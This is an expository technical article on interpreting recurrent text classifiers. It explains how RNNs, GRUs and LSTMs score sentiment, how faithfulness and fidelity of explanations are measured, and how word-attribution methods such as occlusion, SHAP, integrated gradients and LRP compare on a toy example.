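# Interpreting recurrent neural networks for text: what existing tools show and what they leave unanswered

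## How a recurrent network classifies text

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In a text, the elements are tokens (words or pieces of words). A common task is classification, such as scoring a restaurant review as positive or negative. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the best-known variant, the long short-term memory (LSTM), in 1997. In the mid-2010s, recurrent networks were the leading approach to machine translation and speech recognition. The Transformer architecture then replaced them in most language work. It lets every token draw directly on other tokens instead of carrying a state along.

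Interpreting a recurrent network means working out what computation its trained weights perform. We can inspect every weight and intermediate value, and the equations fit on half a page, but these don't explain why the network classified one review as positive and another as negative.

### From tokens to a score

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table then assigns each token a vector, called its embedding, and training adjusts this table along with the rest of the network. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, converted all text to lower case, built a vocabulary from the 32,768 most common words in each dataset and gave each token an embedding of 128 numbers. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so "good" has the same vector in "good food" and "not good". Any effect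 of context has to arise later, in the hidden state.

Write $x_t$ for the embedding of the $t$-th token and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that token. The network computes

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $F$, the update, is one function with one set of trained weights, the same at every position in the text. The starting state $h_0$ is either all zeros or a vector that training adjusts like any other weight. After the last token, number $T$, the state $h_T$ is all that remains of the text. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, call it a summary of the whole input sequence.

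A final linear layer, the readout, turns this summary into one score per label:

$$y = W h_T + b$$

These scores are the logits. Each row of $W$ belongs to one label, and the label's logit is the dot product of that row with the final state, plus a constant. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With two labels, a single logit $w^\top h_T + b$ is enough. The prediction is positive if the logit is above zero and negative if it is below, and it is more confident the further the logit is from zero. A logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of the positive label, and a logit of 2 to about 88%.

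Because the readout is linear, only the part of $h_T$ that lies along the readout vectors affects the prediction. In a two-label classifier with 256 units, that is one direction out of 256. The other 255 can still matter at earlier tokens, because a component of the state that has no effect on the readout at token 10 can change how the network updates the state at token 11, and so affect the final logit.

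Training uses texts with known labels and adjusts all the network's weights to make the correct labels more probable. The labels don't specify what the hidden state should hold after each word. The network develops its own way of storing the text so far during training, and researchers have to work out what it is afterwards.

### A network with one unit

A hidden state of a single number already shows most of what matters here. Let the state start at 0, let a positive final state count as a positive review, and let the update be

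$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + v(x_t)$$

with $v(\text{good}) = 1$, $v(\text{bad}) = -1$ and $v(\text{the}) = 0$. On the text "good the bad the" the unit goes through these steps:

| Token | Carried over, $0.9\,h_{t-1}$ | Added, $v(x_t)$ | New state $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| bad | 0.81 | −1 | −0.19 |
| the | −0.171 | 0 | −0.171 |

The text contains one good word and one bad word, and the unit classifies it as negative because the later word counts for more. Written as a sum, the recursion is $h_T = \sum_t 0.9^{\,T-t}\, v(x_t)$. "Good" is followed by three more updates, so it contributes 0.729, while "bad" is followed by one and contributes −0.9. If the two words were swapped, giving "bad the good the", the final state would be +0.171.

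The factor 0.9 therefore sets how quickly a word's weight fades. A word loses more than half its weight within seven tokens. In a review of 143 words, the mean length in the Yelp dataset that Aitken and colleagues used, the first word would keep almost none of its weight, about three ten-millionths. With a factor of 1, nothing would fade, and the unit would end at 0 on "good the bad the". It would then be a bag-of-words model, a classifier that adds up one weight per word and ignores word order.

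Neither version can handle "not good" properly. Suppose "not" has a value $a$. Starting from 0, the state after "not good" is $0.9a + 1$, which is negative if $a$ is below about −1.11. The unit can then output a negative score for "not good", but only because "not" acts as a bad word; "good" still adds 1. The state after "not bad" is $0.9a - 1$, so $a = -2$ gives −2.8, compared with −1 for "bad" alone. "Not bad" comes out positive only if $a$ is above about 1.11, so no value of $a$ gives both phrases the right sign.

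Adding more units would not help as long as the update remains a sum of one term for the old state and one for the new word. An example is the update $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, with matrices $A$ and $B$ of any size and a readout vector $w$. The logit of a text that ends in "good", minus the logit of the same text ending in "bad", is $w^\top B (x_{\text{good}} - x_{\text{bad}})$. This difference does not depend on the earlier words, so replacing "bad" with "good" changes the logit by the same amount after "not" as after "the".

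What is missing is an update in which the effect of a word depends on the state the word meets. One extra number is enough for a crude version. Let $n_t$ be 1 if token $t$ is "not" and 0 otherwise, give "not" itself the value 0, and let the score follow

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + (1 - 2n_{t-1})\,v(x_t)$$

Now "not good" gives −1 and "not bad" gives +1, because the stored $n$ reverses the sign of the next word. This repair fails on "not very good", because $n$ is back at 0 by the time the network reads "good". A usable version would have to hold $n$ for several tokens and then reset it to 0.

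### The plain network, the GRU and the LSTM

Practical networks get their state-dependent updates in different ways. The plain recurrent network (also "vanilla" or tanh network) uses

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The squeezing makes the effect of a word depend on the state: a unit already pushed close to 1 hardly responds to a further push. One such unit still can't reverse a word, since tanh only ever rises. Several units can. If "good" raises the logit through one unit and lowers it through another, a preceding "not" that saturates the first unit leaves the second in charge. Sentiment classifiers make little use of this in practice. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that the plain network they trained scored "awesome" and "not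 awesome" much alike, while their gated networks separated the two.

The plain network's second weakness is that it replaces the entire content of every unit with a newly computed value at each token, so it has to recompute anything it keeps. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) describes this as overwriting. It also makes training harder. The signal used to adjust the weights for an early word's effect on the final error must pass back through every replacement, and it usually shrinks exponentially on the way (the vanishing gradient problem).

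Gates address both problems. A gate is a learned value between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal and so controls how much of it gets through. The network computes each gate afresh at every token, from the current word and the previous state. Cho and colleagues introduced the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which has two. In the notation of Chung and colleagues, with $\sigma$ for the logistic function, $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication and the constant bias terms omitted:

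$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$
$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The vector $\tilde h_t$ is the candidate for the new state. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters the candidate; when it is near 0, the network computes the candidate as if the current token were the first of the text. The update gate $z_t$ sets the proportions in which the old state and the candidate mix. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of lecture notes, compares this gate to a valve that blends hot and cold water. If $z_t$ is fixed at 0.1 and the candidate depends only on the current word, the last line becomes $0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,\tilde h_t$, which is the one-unit example up to scale. In a GRU, unlike in that example, each unit has its own retention factor,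 which changes from word to word.

Papers define the update gate differently. Cho and colleagues and Aitken and colleagues multiply the old state, instead of the candidate, by the update gate. In their versions a value near 1 keeps the old state, while in the equations above it replaces the old state with the candidate. Both versions describe the same family of networks.

The LSTM separates storage from output. Besides $h_t$ it carries a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$, and it has three gates, each a logistic function of $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ with weights of its own:

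$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1}),\quad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1}),\quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1})$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory shows in $h_t$, which is the part that the readout and the next step's gates receive. A GRU has to give up old content in order to take in new content, because one gate controls both. An LSTM can keep everything and add to it. (Chung and colleagues also feed the memory cell into the gates, a connection that Aitken and colleagues leave out. The latter print a logistic function instead of tanh in the line for $\tilde c_t$. That may be a slip, since the memory could then never receive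 a negative addition.)

A fourth design, the update-gate network or UGRNN, is a GRU without the reset gate. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained all four on three collections of reviews: Yelp (500,000 reviews), IMDB (50,000 film reviews) and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (11,855 sentences from film reviews). Their best networks reached these test accuracies:

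| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Plain network | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

The bag-of-words model does surprisingly well. On Yelp the gated networks beat it by about two points and the plain network does worse than it, while on IMDB it beats all four recurrent networks. The IMDB figures probably partly reflect the particular training runs, since Maheswaranathan and Sussillo later reported 91.59% for an LSTM on that dataset, against 89.47% for bag-of-words. Gates matter far more in some other tasks. When Chung and colleagues modelled raw speech, the plain network's error on one dataset (the average negative log-probability, where lower is better) was 7.62, against 0.88 for the GRU and 1.26 for the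 LSTM.

Recurrence has since made a partial return in language processing. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) describes how large language models increasingly combine recurrent layers, including state-space layers such as Mamba-2, with occasional full-attention layers like those in the Transformer. GRU- and LSTM-type networks still perform somewhat worse than Transformers and Mamba-2. For models of about 400 million parameters, *ParaRNN* (2025) reports perplexities (a measure of next-word prediction error, where lower is better) of 18.56 for the GRU type, 18.40 for the LSTM type, 17.00 for a Transformer and 16.49 for Mamba-2.

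### Why trained networks are hard to read

A reader can work out how the one-unit network classifies text from its four constants. A GRU of the size that Aitken and colleagues trained on real text has 256 units, and the corresponding LSTM carries 512 numbers from token to token, 256 in each of its two vectors. All of these values can change at every token, so a Yelp review of average length produces more than 36,000 state values in the GRU. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted every unit of an LSTM over the first 150 tokens of a positive and a negative review, and described the individual traces as inscrutable at a glance. Some units in such networks follow something recognisable, but most have no clear interpretation.

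The weights are no easier to read. In a bag-of-words model each weight belongs to one word, so sorting the weights lists the words that count most. The update of a GRU with 256 units and 128-number embeddings has about 296,000 weights, and none belongs to a particular word or position, because the same matrices process "not", "delicious" and "parking" wherever they appear. A weight may matter for negation at one step and have no effect at the next, depending on the state. Aitken and colleagues add that training shapes the whole network at once, so there is no reason to expect parts with separate functions that could be tested one by one. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), who present a visual tool for exploring hidden states in *LSTMVis*, likewise attribute the difficulty to the repeated transformation of large hidden states under conditions that change over time.

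That repetition is especially awkward for early words. The network has no direct path from token 5 to the readout. Whatever "delicious" did to the state at token 5 has to survive every later update to reach the logit. In the one-unit example this costs a factor of 0.9 per step, and the arithmetic is trivial. In a real network the factor is a matrix, the recurrent Jacobian, which records how a small change in each entry of the old state would alter each entry of the new one. The effect of a small change at token 5 on the final state is the product of all the Jacobians that follow:

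$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_5} = J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_6$$

Each matrix in the product depends on the state and the word at its own step. Changing the end of a review can therefore change how much its beginning affects the classification, even though the network computed the early states before it processed the later words.

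## Deciding what an explanation must account for

Someone who asks why a network classified a review as positive may want any of several answers. The toy network from the end of the one-unit example carries a score $m_t$ and a marker $n_t$ for a preceding "not". Suppose it has classified "not bad" as positive. We could answer that both words mattered. We could describe what the state stores after "not", which is a score of 0 and a marker set to 1. We could explain that the marker turns the −1 that "bad" normally adds into +1, or that the readout uses only the sign of the final score. These answers are all true, but we couldn't tell from them that the same network gets "not very good" wrong. To explain the network fully, we therefore also need to state which texts the explanation holds for. For a trained network, we should add whether it holds for a second training run, and for an LSTM as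 well as a GRU.

Most methods answer only one of these questions. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) compare the main families in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*. Methods that score each input word identify the influential words but treat the recurrent part of the network as a black box. Methods such as LIME fit a simple model around one text, which explains that prediction but not the network in general. Sanchez-Karhunen et al. prefer to study how the hidden state moves, which they present as a complement to the other two approaches.

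In their own networks, which recognise what a user is asking for, they separately measure how well the hidden states for each type of request cluster and how well the readout vector for that type lines up with the cluster. A classifier can have trouble with either. The clusters were tidy on a balanced dataset but degraded for the rare request types of an unbalanced one, so an account that fits one dataset may not fit another.

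### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two. This is easy to do in sentiment classification, where a highlighted "delicious" looks like a good explanation of a positive score regardless of how the network used the word.

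Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at judging when to trust the model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude both user performance and human ratings from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude correct labels provided by humans, since an explanation has to cover the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. They want researchers to grade faithfulness instead of passing or failing a method. Every explanation simplifies and so will fail on some input, and it is more useful to know how often it fails and on what kind of text.

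We still have to decide what to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. This problem remains even for small recurrent networks, where we can print every number they compute, because a printout of 36,000 state values is not yet a decision process that an explanation could match.

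The proxies can also contradict each other. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three common ones can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted label's probability when the network receives only the words in the explanation (lower is better). Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are deleted (higher is better). Infidelity, which applies to explanations that give every word a number, is the average squared difference between the change in score predicted from those numbers and the actual change, over a chosen set of alterations to the input.

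The toy network is enough to produce one such reversal. On "good not bad" its score ends at 1.81. If we treat this as a logit, the probability of the positive label is 86%. Suppose an explanation may name only one word:

| Word named | Probability with only this word | Probability without this word |
|---|---|---|
| good | 73% | 73% |
| not | 50% | 48% |
| bad | 27% | 71% |

"Good" is the best choice by sufficiency, because it keeps the probability highest by itself. The best choice by comprehensiveness is "not", because deleting it leaves "good bad" and changes the prediction to negative. Both results are correct, so nobody can test the claim that a word is "important" unless it is clear which measure is meant.

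Shanklin and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They argue that faithfulness is a shared but incompletely specified requirement, and that an evaluation must specify what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. They limit their argument to word scores and selected words, but it seems to apply just as well to claims about the hidden state. For example, "this direction stores the sentiment so far" could mean that the sentiment can be read from that direction, or that changing the state along it changes the prediction.

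*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical criterion: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The paper applies this to language models that explain their own answers, but it also suits small classifiers well. An observer who believes that the toy network counts words will expect "not bad" and "bad not" to get the same score, while one who knows about the marker will correctly expect +1 and −0.9. Because the criterion only tests predictions of behaviour, it can't distinguish between different mechanisms that behave alike.

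### Fidelity and accuracy

Some explanations are models that can classify text, such as a decision tree or a weighted word list. For these, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the simpler model gives the same output as the network, while accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct label. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) separates the two by training a simple model for each of 8,922 medical codes on the network's predictions instead of the true labels, then checking how closely the outputs match.

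Similar accuracy is weak evidence of fidelity. In the Yelp results that Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported in 2019, the GRU misclassifies 4.16% of test reviews and the bag-of-words model 6.63%. Because there are only two labels, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. They could disagree on as few as 2.47% of the reviews, if the bag-of-words model also gets every review wrong that the GRU does, or as many as 10.79%, if they share no errors. The accuracies alone therefore show only that the bag-of-words model's fidelity to the GRU, the share of reviews on which they agree, is between 89.2% and 97.5%.

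In the same paper, a linear model trained directly on the labels, and not derived from the LSTM, came within about 3% of the LSTM's accuracy. Linear approximations computed from the LSTM itself classified much worse. They were about 10% off at each step, and these errors built up over a review.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so even a high-fidelity stand-in model may contain mechanisms that the original lacks. A stand-in may also match the original less well on data unlike the test data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares language models with simplified copies. The copies behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of data but less so on unfamiliar kinds, such as code in programming languages that the models had not seen. Using the copies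 often led to underestimates of how well the originals would generalise. Fidelity measured on Yelp reviews may therefore not hold for other text.

### Measuring what the network does beyond counting words

It is worth checking whether a network uses context before trying to explain how. The bag-of-words model is the natural baseline because it can't use word order.

On Yelp, the GRU is 2.47 percentage points more accurate than the bag-of-words model. The test set has about 40,000 reviews (calculated from the counts that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo give), so the GRU classifies roughly 990 more reviews correctly. Word counts don't explain this gain, which equals more than a third of the bag-of-words model's errors. Yet an explanation that omitted context entirely could still look very good on average.

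On IMDB, the bag-of-words model reaches 88.53% accuracy and beats all four recurrent networks, so there is no accuracy gain for word order to explain. The networks may still use word order. One of them might read "not good" correctly in some reviews but misclassify as many others because of overfitting. Their accuracy therefore can't support any claim about how they handle negation or phrasing, and such a claim has to be tested by changing the input and observing the output.

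The baseline varies a little from paper to paper. In 2020 Maheswaranathan and Sussillo report 93.57% for bag-of-words on Yelp, with the same four network scores as before, which cuts the GRU's lead from 2.47 points to 2.27. On IMDB the GRU, the UGRNN and the plain network are now within 0.2 points of bag-of-words, and only the LSTM is clearly ahead. The 2020 LSTM's scores therefore show something to explain that the 2019 LSTM's scores did not, although the architecture and the dataset are the same.

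Shuffling the words of a review directly tests whether a network uses their order. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did this to the test reviews for networks trained on normal reviews. On Yelp, the GRU lost about 4 points of accuracy and the other gated networks lost a similar amount, while shuffling made no difference to the plain network's accuracy. This fits the plain network's accuracy on normal reviews, which is slightly below that of a bag-of-words model.

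The 4-point drop from shuffling is larger than the GRU's lead over the bag-of-words model, so the GRU does somewhat worse on shuffled text than a model that never used word order. This is probably because shuffling adds false information as well as removing order. It puts "not" in front of words that it never modified, and the network responds to the accidental phrase. The drop therefore measures how much the network relies on word order, and overstates how much word order helps it.

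Shuffling also doesn't identify what kind of order matters. It can change the output of the one-unit network too, although that network can't handle negation and only gives later words more weight. To separate negation from position, we need narrower changes, such as moving a "not" while leaving everything else in place. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo recovered over 90% of the GRU's lead by adding both kinds of context to a bag-of-words model. The plain network's accuracy didn't change, but its predictions might have, if as many reviews switched from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Counting the reviews whose predicted label changes would show whether this happened.

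### Several training runs and the network's errors

Training starts from random weights and processes the texts in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained the same LSTM classifier with ten seeds. Unlike the network described so far, theirs reads the text in both directions and has an attention layer. The classifier's accuracy on IMDB averaged 89.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.34 points. In the 2019 table, the bag-of-words model leads the recurrent networks on IMDB by between 0.57 and 1.67 points, so a different seed could plausibly reverse some of those comparisons.

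The explanations varied more than the accuracy did. Across the models that Madhyastha and Jain tested, on average 40 to 60% of the most important units of an explanation differed from seed to seed, and the instability was similar for attention, gradients and LIME. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found the same problem in Transformer classifiers. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of a pretrained encoder. Each pair agreed on nearly all predictions. They then ranked the words by a simple gradient score and compared the top quarter from each classifier. The overlap (words in both lists as a share of words in either) averaged 68%, about the same as the 69% average between a trained network and one whose top layers were still random.

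Zafar and colleagues also deleted words in order of importance until the prediction changed. Even for the networks with random top layers, the methods found influential words faster than random choice did. Beating random choice is therefore too weak a test of a word-scoring method, and evaluations should report results from an untrained network alongside those from the trained one.

When two equally good networks yield different word rankings, the method may be flawed or the networks may work differently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind many tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This would imply that the method is flawed, but the assumption seems doubtful for recurrent networks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained on the same task can develop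 qualitatively different dynamics depending on their starting weights. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also finds structurally distinct solutions with the same input-output behaviour.

When networks trained from different seeds agree, they show which solution training tends to find, but other solutions may still exist. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that networks trained on many neuroscience-style tasks collapse to effectively the same minimal solution. None of these three papers studies text classification, so how much sentiment networks differ internally is an open question. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism, a line attractor, in nearly all their combinations of architecture and dataset, but they analysed only the best-performing network for each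 combination.

An explanation should be tested separately on the network's mistakes, using held-out texts that were not used to train the network or build the explanation. An explanation that always output the true label would match the Yelp GRU on 95.84% of test reviews, but it would contain no information about the GRU and would be wrong about every one of its roughly 1,660 errors. Because predicting the network's output differs from predicting the true label only on those errors, fidelity on misclassified reviews should be reported separately from the overall figure. A word-counting explanation, for instance, should predict which reviews the GRU misclassifies, and in which of those the word count also favors the wrong label.

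## Scoring the contribution of each word

A common way to explain a single prediction is a heatmap, which colours each word in the text by how much it contributed to the output. The number behind each colour is called an attribution. Different methods of calculating attributions often give different scores for the same network and text. Approximation errors cause some of this disagreement. Much of the rest arises because "contribution" has no single meaning once words affect each other.

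The toy network that stores a marker after "not" illustrates this. On "good not bad" it ends at 1.81. Let $g$, $n$ and $b$ be 1 if "good", "not" and "bad" are in their places, and 0 if a neutral word such as "the" stands there instead. The output is then

$$f = 0.81\,g - b + 2\,nb$$

"Good" adds 0.81 whatever the other words are, and "bad" by itself subtracts 1. The last term appears only when "not" and "bad" are both present. It doesn't belong to either word alone, so every attribution method needs a rule for assigning the 2.

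### Altering the text

Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a zero vector and records how much the output falls:

$$R_t = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_t = 0)$$

Occlusion needs one run of the network per word, plus one for the original text, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In the toy example, occluding "not" lowers the output by 2 and occluding "bad" lowers it by 1. Either change removes the joint term, so occlusion counts that term twice and the three scores add up to 3.81.

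Occlusion, which scores a word by how much the output changes when the word is removed, can miss words that matter if they are redundant. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several LSTMs by hand so that their workings were known in advance. One of these LSTMs checks whether a string contains certain ordered pairs, such as an "a" somewhere before a "b". On "aacb", occlusion gives each "a" a score of 0, because the other "a" still forms the pair with "b".

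LIME masks random subsets of the words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. If $z_k$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the words kept in sample $k$, LIME chooses the weights $v$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \pi_k \left(f(z_k) - v_0 - v \cdot z_k\right)^2$$

where $\pi_k$ is larger for samples closer to the original text. The weights in $v$ are the attributions, and the cost is one run per sample. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000 samples. Going from 100 to 1,000 helped, especially on longer texts, while 3,000 brought little more.

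SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one by one. A word's Shapley value is the change it causes when it is added, averaged over all possible orders $\pi$:

$$R_t = \frac{1}{T!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ f(S_{\pi,t} \cup \{t\}) - f(S_{\pi,t}) \right]$$

Here $S_{\pi,t}$ is the set of words that come before word $t$ in the order $\pi$. In half of the orders "bad" completes the pair "not bad" and is credited with the 2, and in the other half "not" is, so each gets an average of 1 from the pair. The scores now have the correct sum, but "bad" ends up with −1 + 1 = 0. A heatmap would leave it blank, as if the network had ignored it, although replacing "bad" with "the" would lower the output by 1. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^T$ subsets of the words, so in practice SHAP has to approximate.

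All of these methods run the network on texts with words missing. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) argues that such texts are unlikely to occur in natural language. A network's response to a text unlike any in its training data may be a poor guide to how it processes real reviews.

### Using gradients

The gradient of the logit with respect to a word's embedding measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that embedding. In a recurrent network, this gradient is the product of the readout vector, the recurrent Jacobians for all later tokens and the input Jacobian (the derivative of the update with respect to the current word). One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every word in the text.

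The simplest score is the squared length of this gradient, $R_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f \rVert^2$. It is never negative, so it can't separate words that support a label from words that count against it. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) used it in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* to list the ten words most relevant to the label "very positive" in 2,210 sentences from film reviews. The list includes "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully".

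Gradient times input restores the sign by taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

$$R_t = x_t^\top \nabla_{x_t} f$$

In the toy example, it gives the same scores as occlusion because the output changes linearly with each word when the others stay fixed. It works poorly when units saturate. If one strong word pushes a tanh unit close to 1, the gradient through that unit is close to 0, so that word gets almost no credit.

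Integrated gradients address saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline text $\bar x$, often all zeros, to the real one:

$$R_t = (x_t - \bar x_t)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f\big(\bar x + \alpha (x - \bar x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. In practice, a sum over 50 to 1,000 steps approximates the integral, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass. For an LSTM, Bastings and colleagues found that scores with 100 and 1,000 steps differed by no more than 3%. The baseline is harder to choose. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) chose a row of full stops after extended experiments and advice from the method's inventors. Even so, numerical problems made the scores unusable for about 6% of their Yelp samples.

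### What to do with a gate

An LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal three times per token, so it has many joint terms like the 2 in the toy example. If a gate $g = 0.5$ multiplies a signal $s = 2$, the product is $z = g \cdot s = 1$. Gradient times input gives the gate a score of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and the signal a score of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. These scores add up to 2, twice the value of $z$ that they are supposed to explain.

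Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids this by conserving the total. It starts with the logit as the relevance of the output and passes that amount backwards through the network, layer by layer. Where a unit $j$ has the value $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each input $i$ receives a share in proportion to what it put in:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

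The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The word scores add up to the logit, apart from what the bias terms and $\epsilon$ absorb. As before, computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass.

This formula covers sums but not products. In 2017, Arras and colleagues added a rule for products that assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In the example, $s$ receives 1 and $g$ receives 0, which add up to the correct total. They reason that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determined how much of the signal got through and therefore how much relevance comes back. Other researchers have split the relevance equally or in proportion to the two values. In this example, a proportional split would give the gate 0.2 and the signal 0.8.

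The rule leaves out the effect a word has through the gates. Suppose that "not" lowers the gate for the next word from 0.5 to 0.05. The signal of 2 now contributes 0.1 instead of 1, and LRP passes 0.1 back to the signal. The missing 0.9 doesn't appear in the scores, and "not" gets no credit through the gate for removing it. In the toy network, if we treat the factor $1 - 2n$ as the gate, "bad" receives +1 and "not" receives 0. (A real gate can't be negative, so an LSTM would need several units to reverse a word.) The heatmap would then show "bad" as a positive word without showing that "not" reversed its sign.

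How much this matters depends on how a trained network handles negation. The candidate $\tilde c_t$ also depends on the previous state, so relevance can reach "not" through the candidate. The credit does disappear in Hao's network for ordered pairs, which counts each "b" that comes after an "a". LRP gives the "b" a positive score and the "a" a score of zero. The "a" only determines whether the "b" counts, much as "not" determines how "bad" counts.

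Hao also found that LRP can give no relevance to any word before a certain point in the text. If the state of the one-unit network does not decay, it goes from 1 to 0 to 1 on "good bad good". At the last step the old state is 0, so it receives no relevance, and the first two words both get a score of 0. In a hand-built network that counts in this way, LRP gave no relevance to openings whose words cancel out in 22% of test strings when the gates were nearly saturated, and in 99.8% when they were closer to full saturation. The network classified every string correctly in both cases. In a trained network with hundreds of units, the whole state will rarely return to exactly zero, so the effect is probably weaker.

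### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues designed contextual decomposition to score phrases as well as single words. It splits every hidden state into a part $\beta_t$ that comes from the chosen phrase alone and a part $\gamma_t$ that involves other words:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The memory cell has a matching split. The difficulty is that the tanh of a sum isn't the sum of the tanhs. The method therefore gives each term its average effect over the orders in which the terms could be added. With two terms, the first gets

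$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\left[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\right]$$

Writing the gates and candidates as sums this way expands each product of a gate and a signal into many small products. Those that involve only the phrase and constants go into $\beta$, and those that mix the phrase with other words go into $\gamma$. The phrase's score is $w^\top \beta_T$.

In the toy network, "not" alone scores 0, "bad" alone scores −1 and "not bad" scores +1. Subtracting the two word scores from the phrase score gives the interaction, $1 - 0 - (-1) = 2$, which is the joint term. For real LSTMs, *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the decomposition only approximates the effect of particular words. Scoring takes one pass per word. The method was designed for LSTMs, but others have extended it to convolutional networks.

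The table shows each method's scores for "good not bad" and the computation it needs to score every word in a Yelp review of average length. The LIME scores are calculated assuming that all eight versions of the toy text have equal weight.

| Method | good | not | bad | Sum | Passes for 143 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.81 | 2 | 1 | 3.81 | 144 forward |
| LIME | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 1,000 to 3,000 forward |
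| Shapley values, exact | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | about $10^{43}$ forward |
| Squared gradient | 0.66 | 4 | 1 | 5.66 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | 0.81 | 2 | 1 | 3.81 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0 | 1 | 1.81 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.81 | 0 | −1 | −0.19 | 143 forward |

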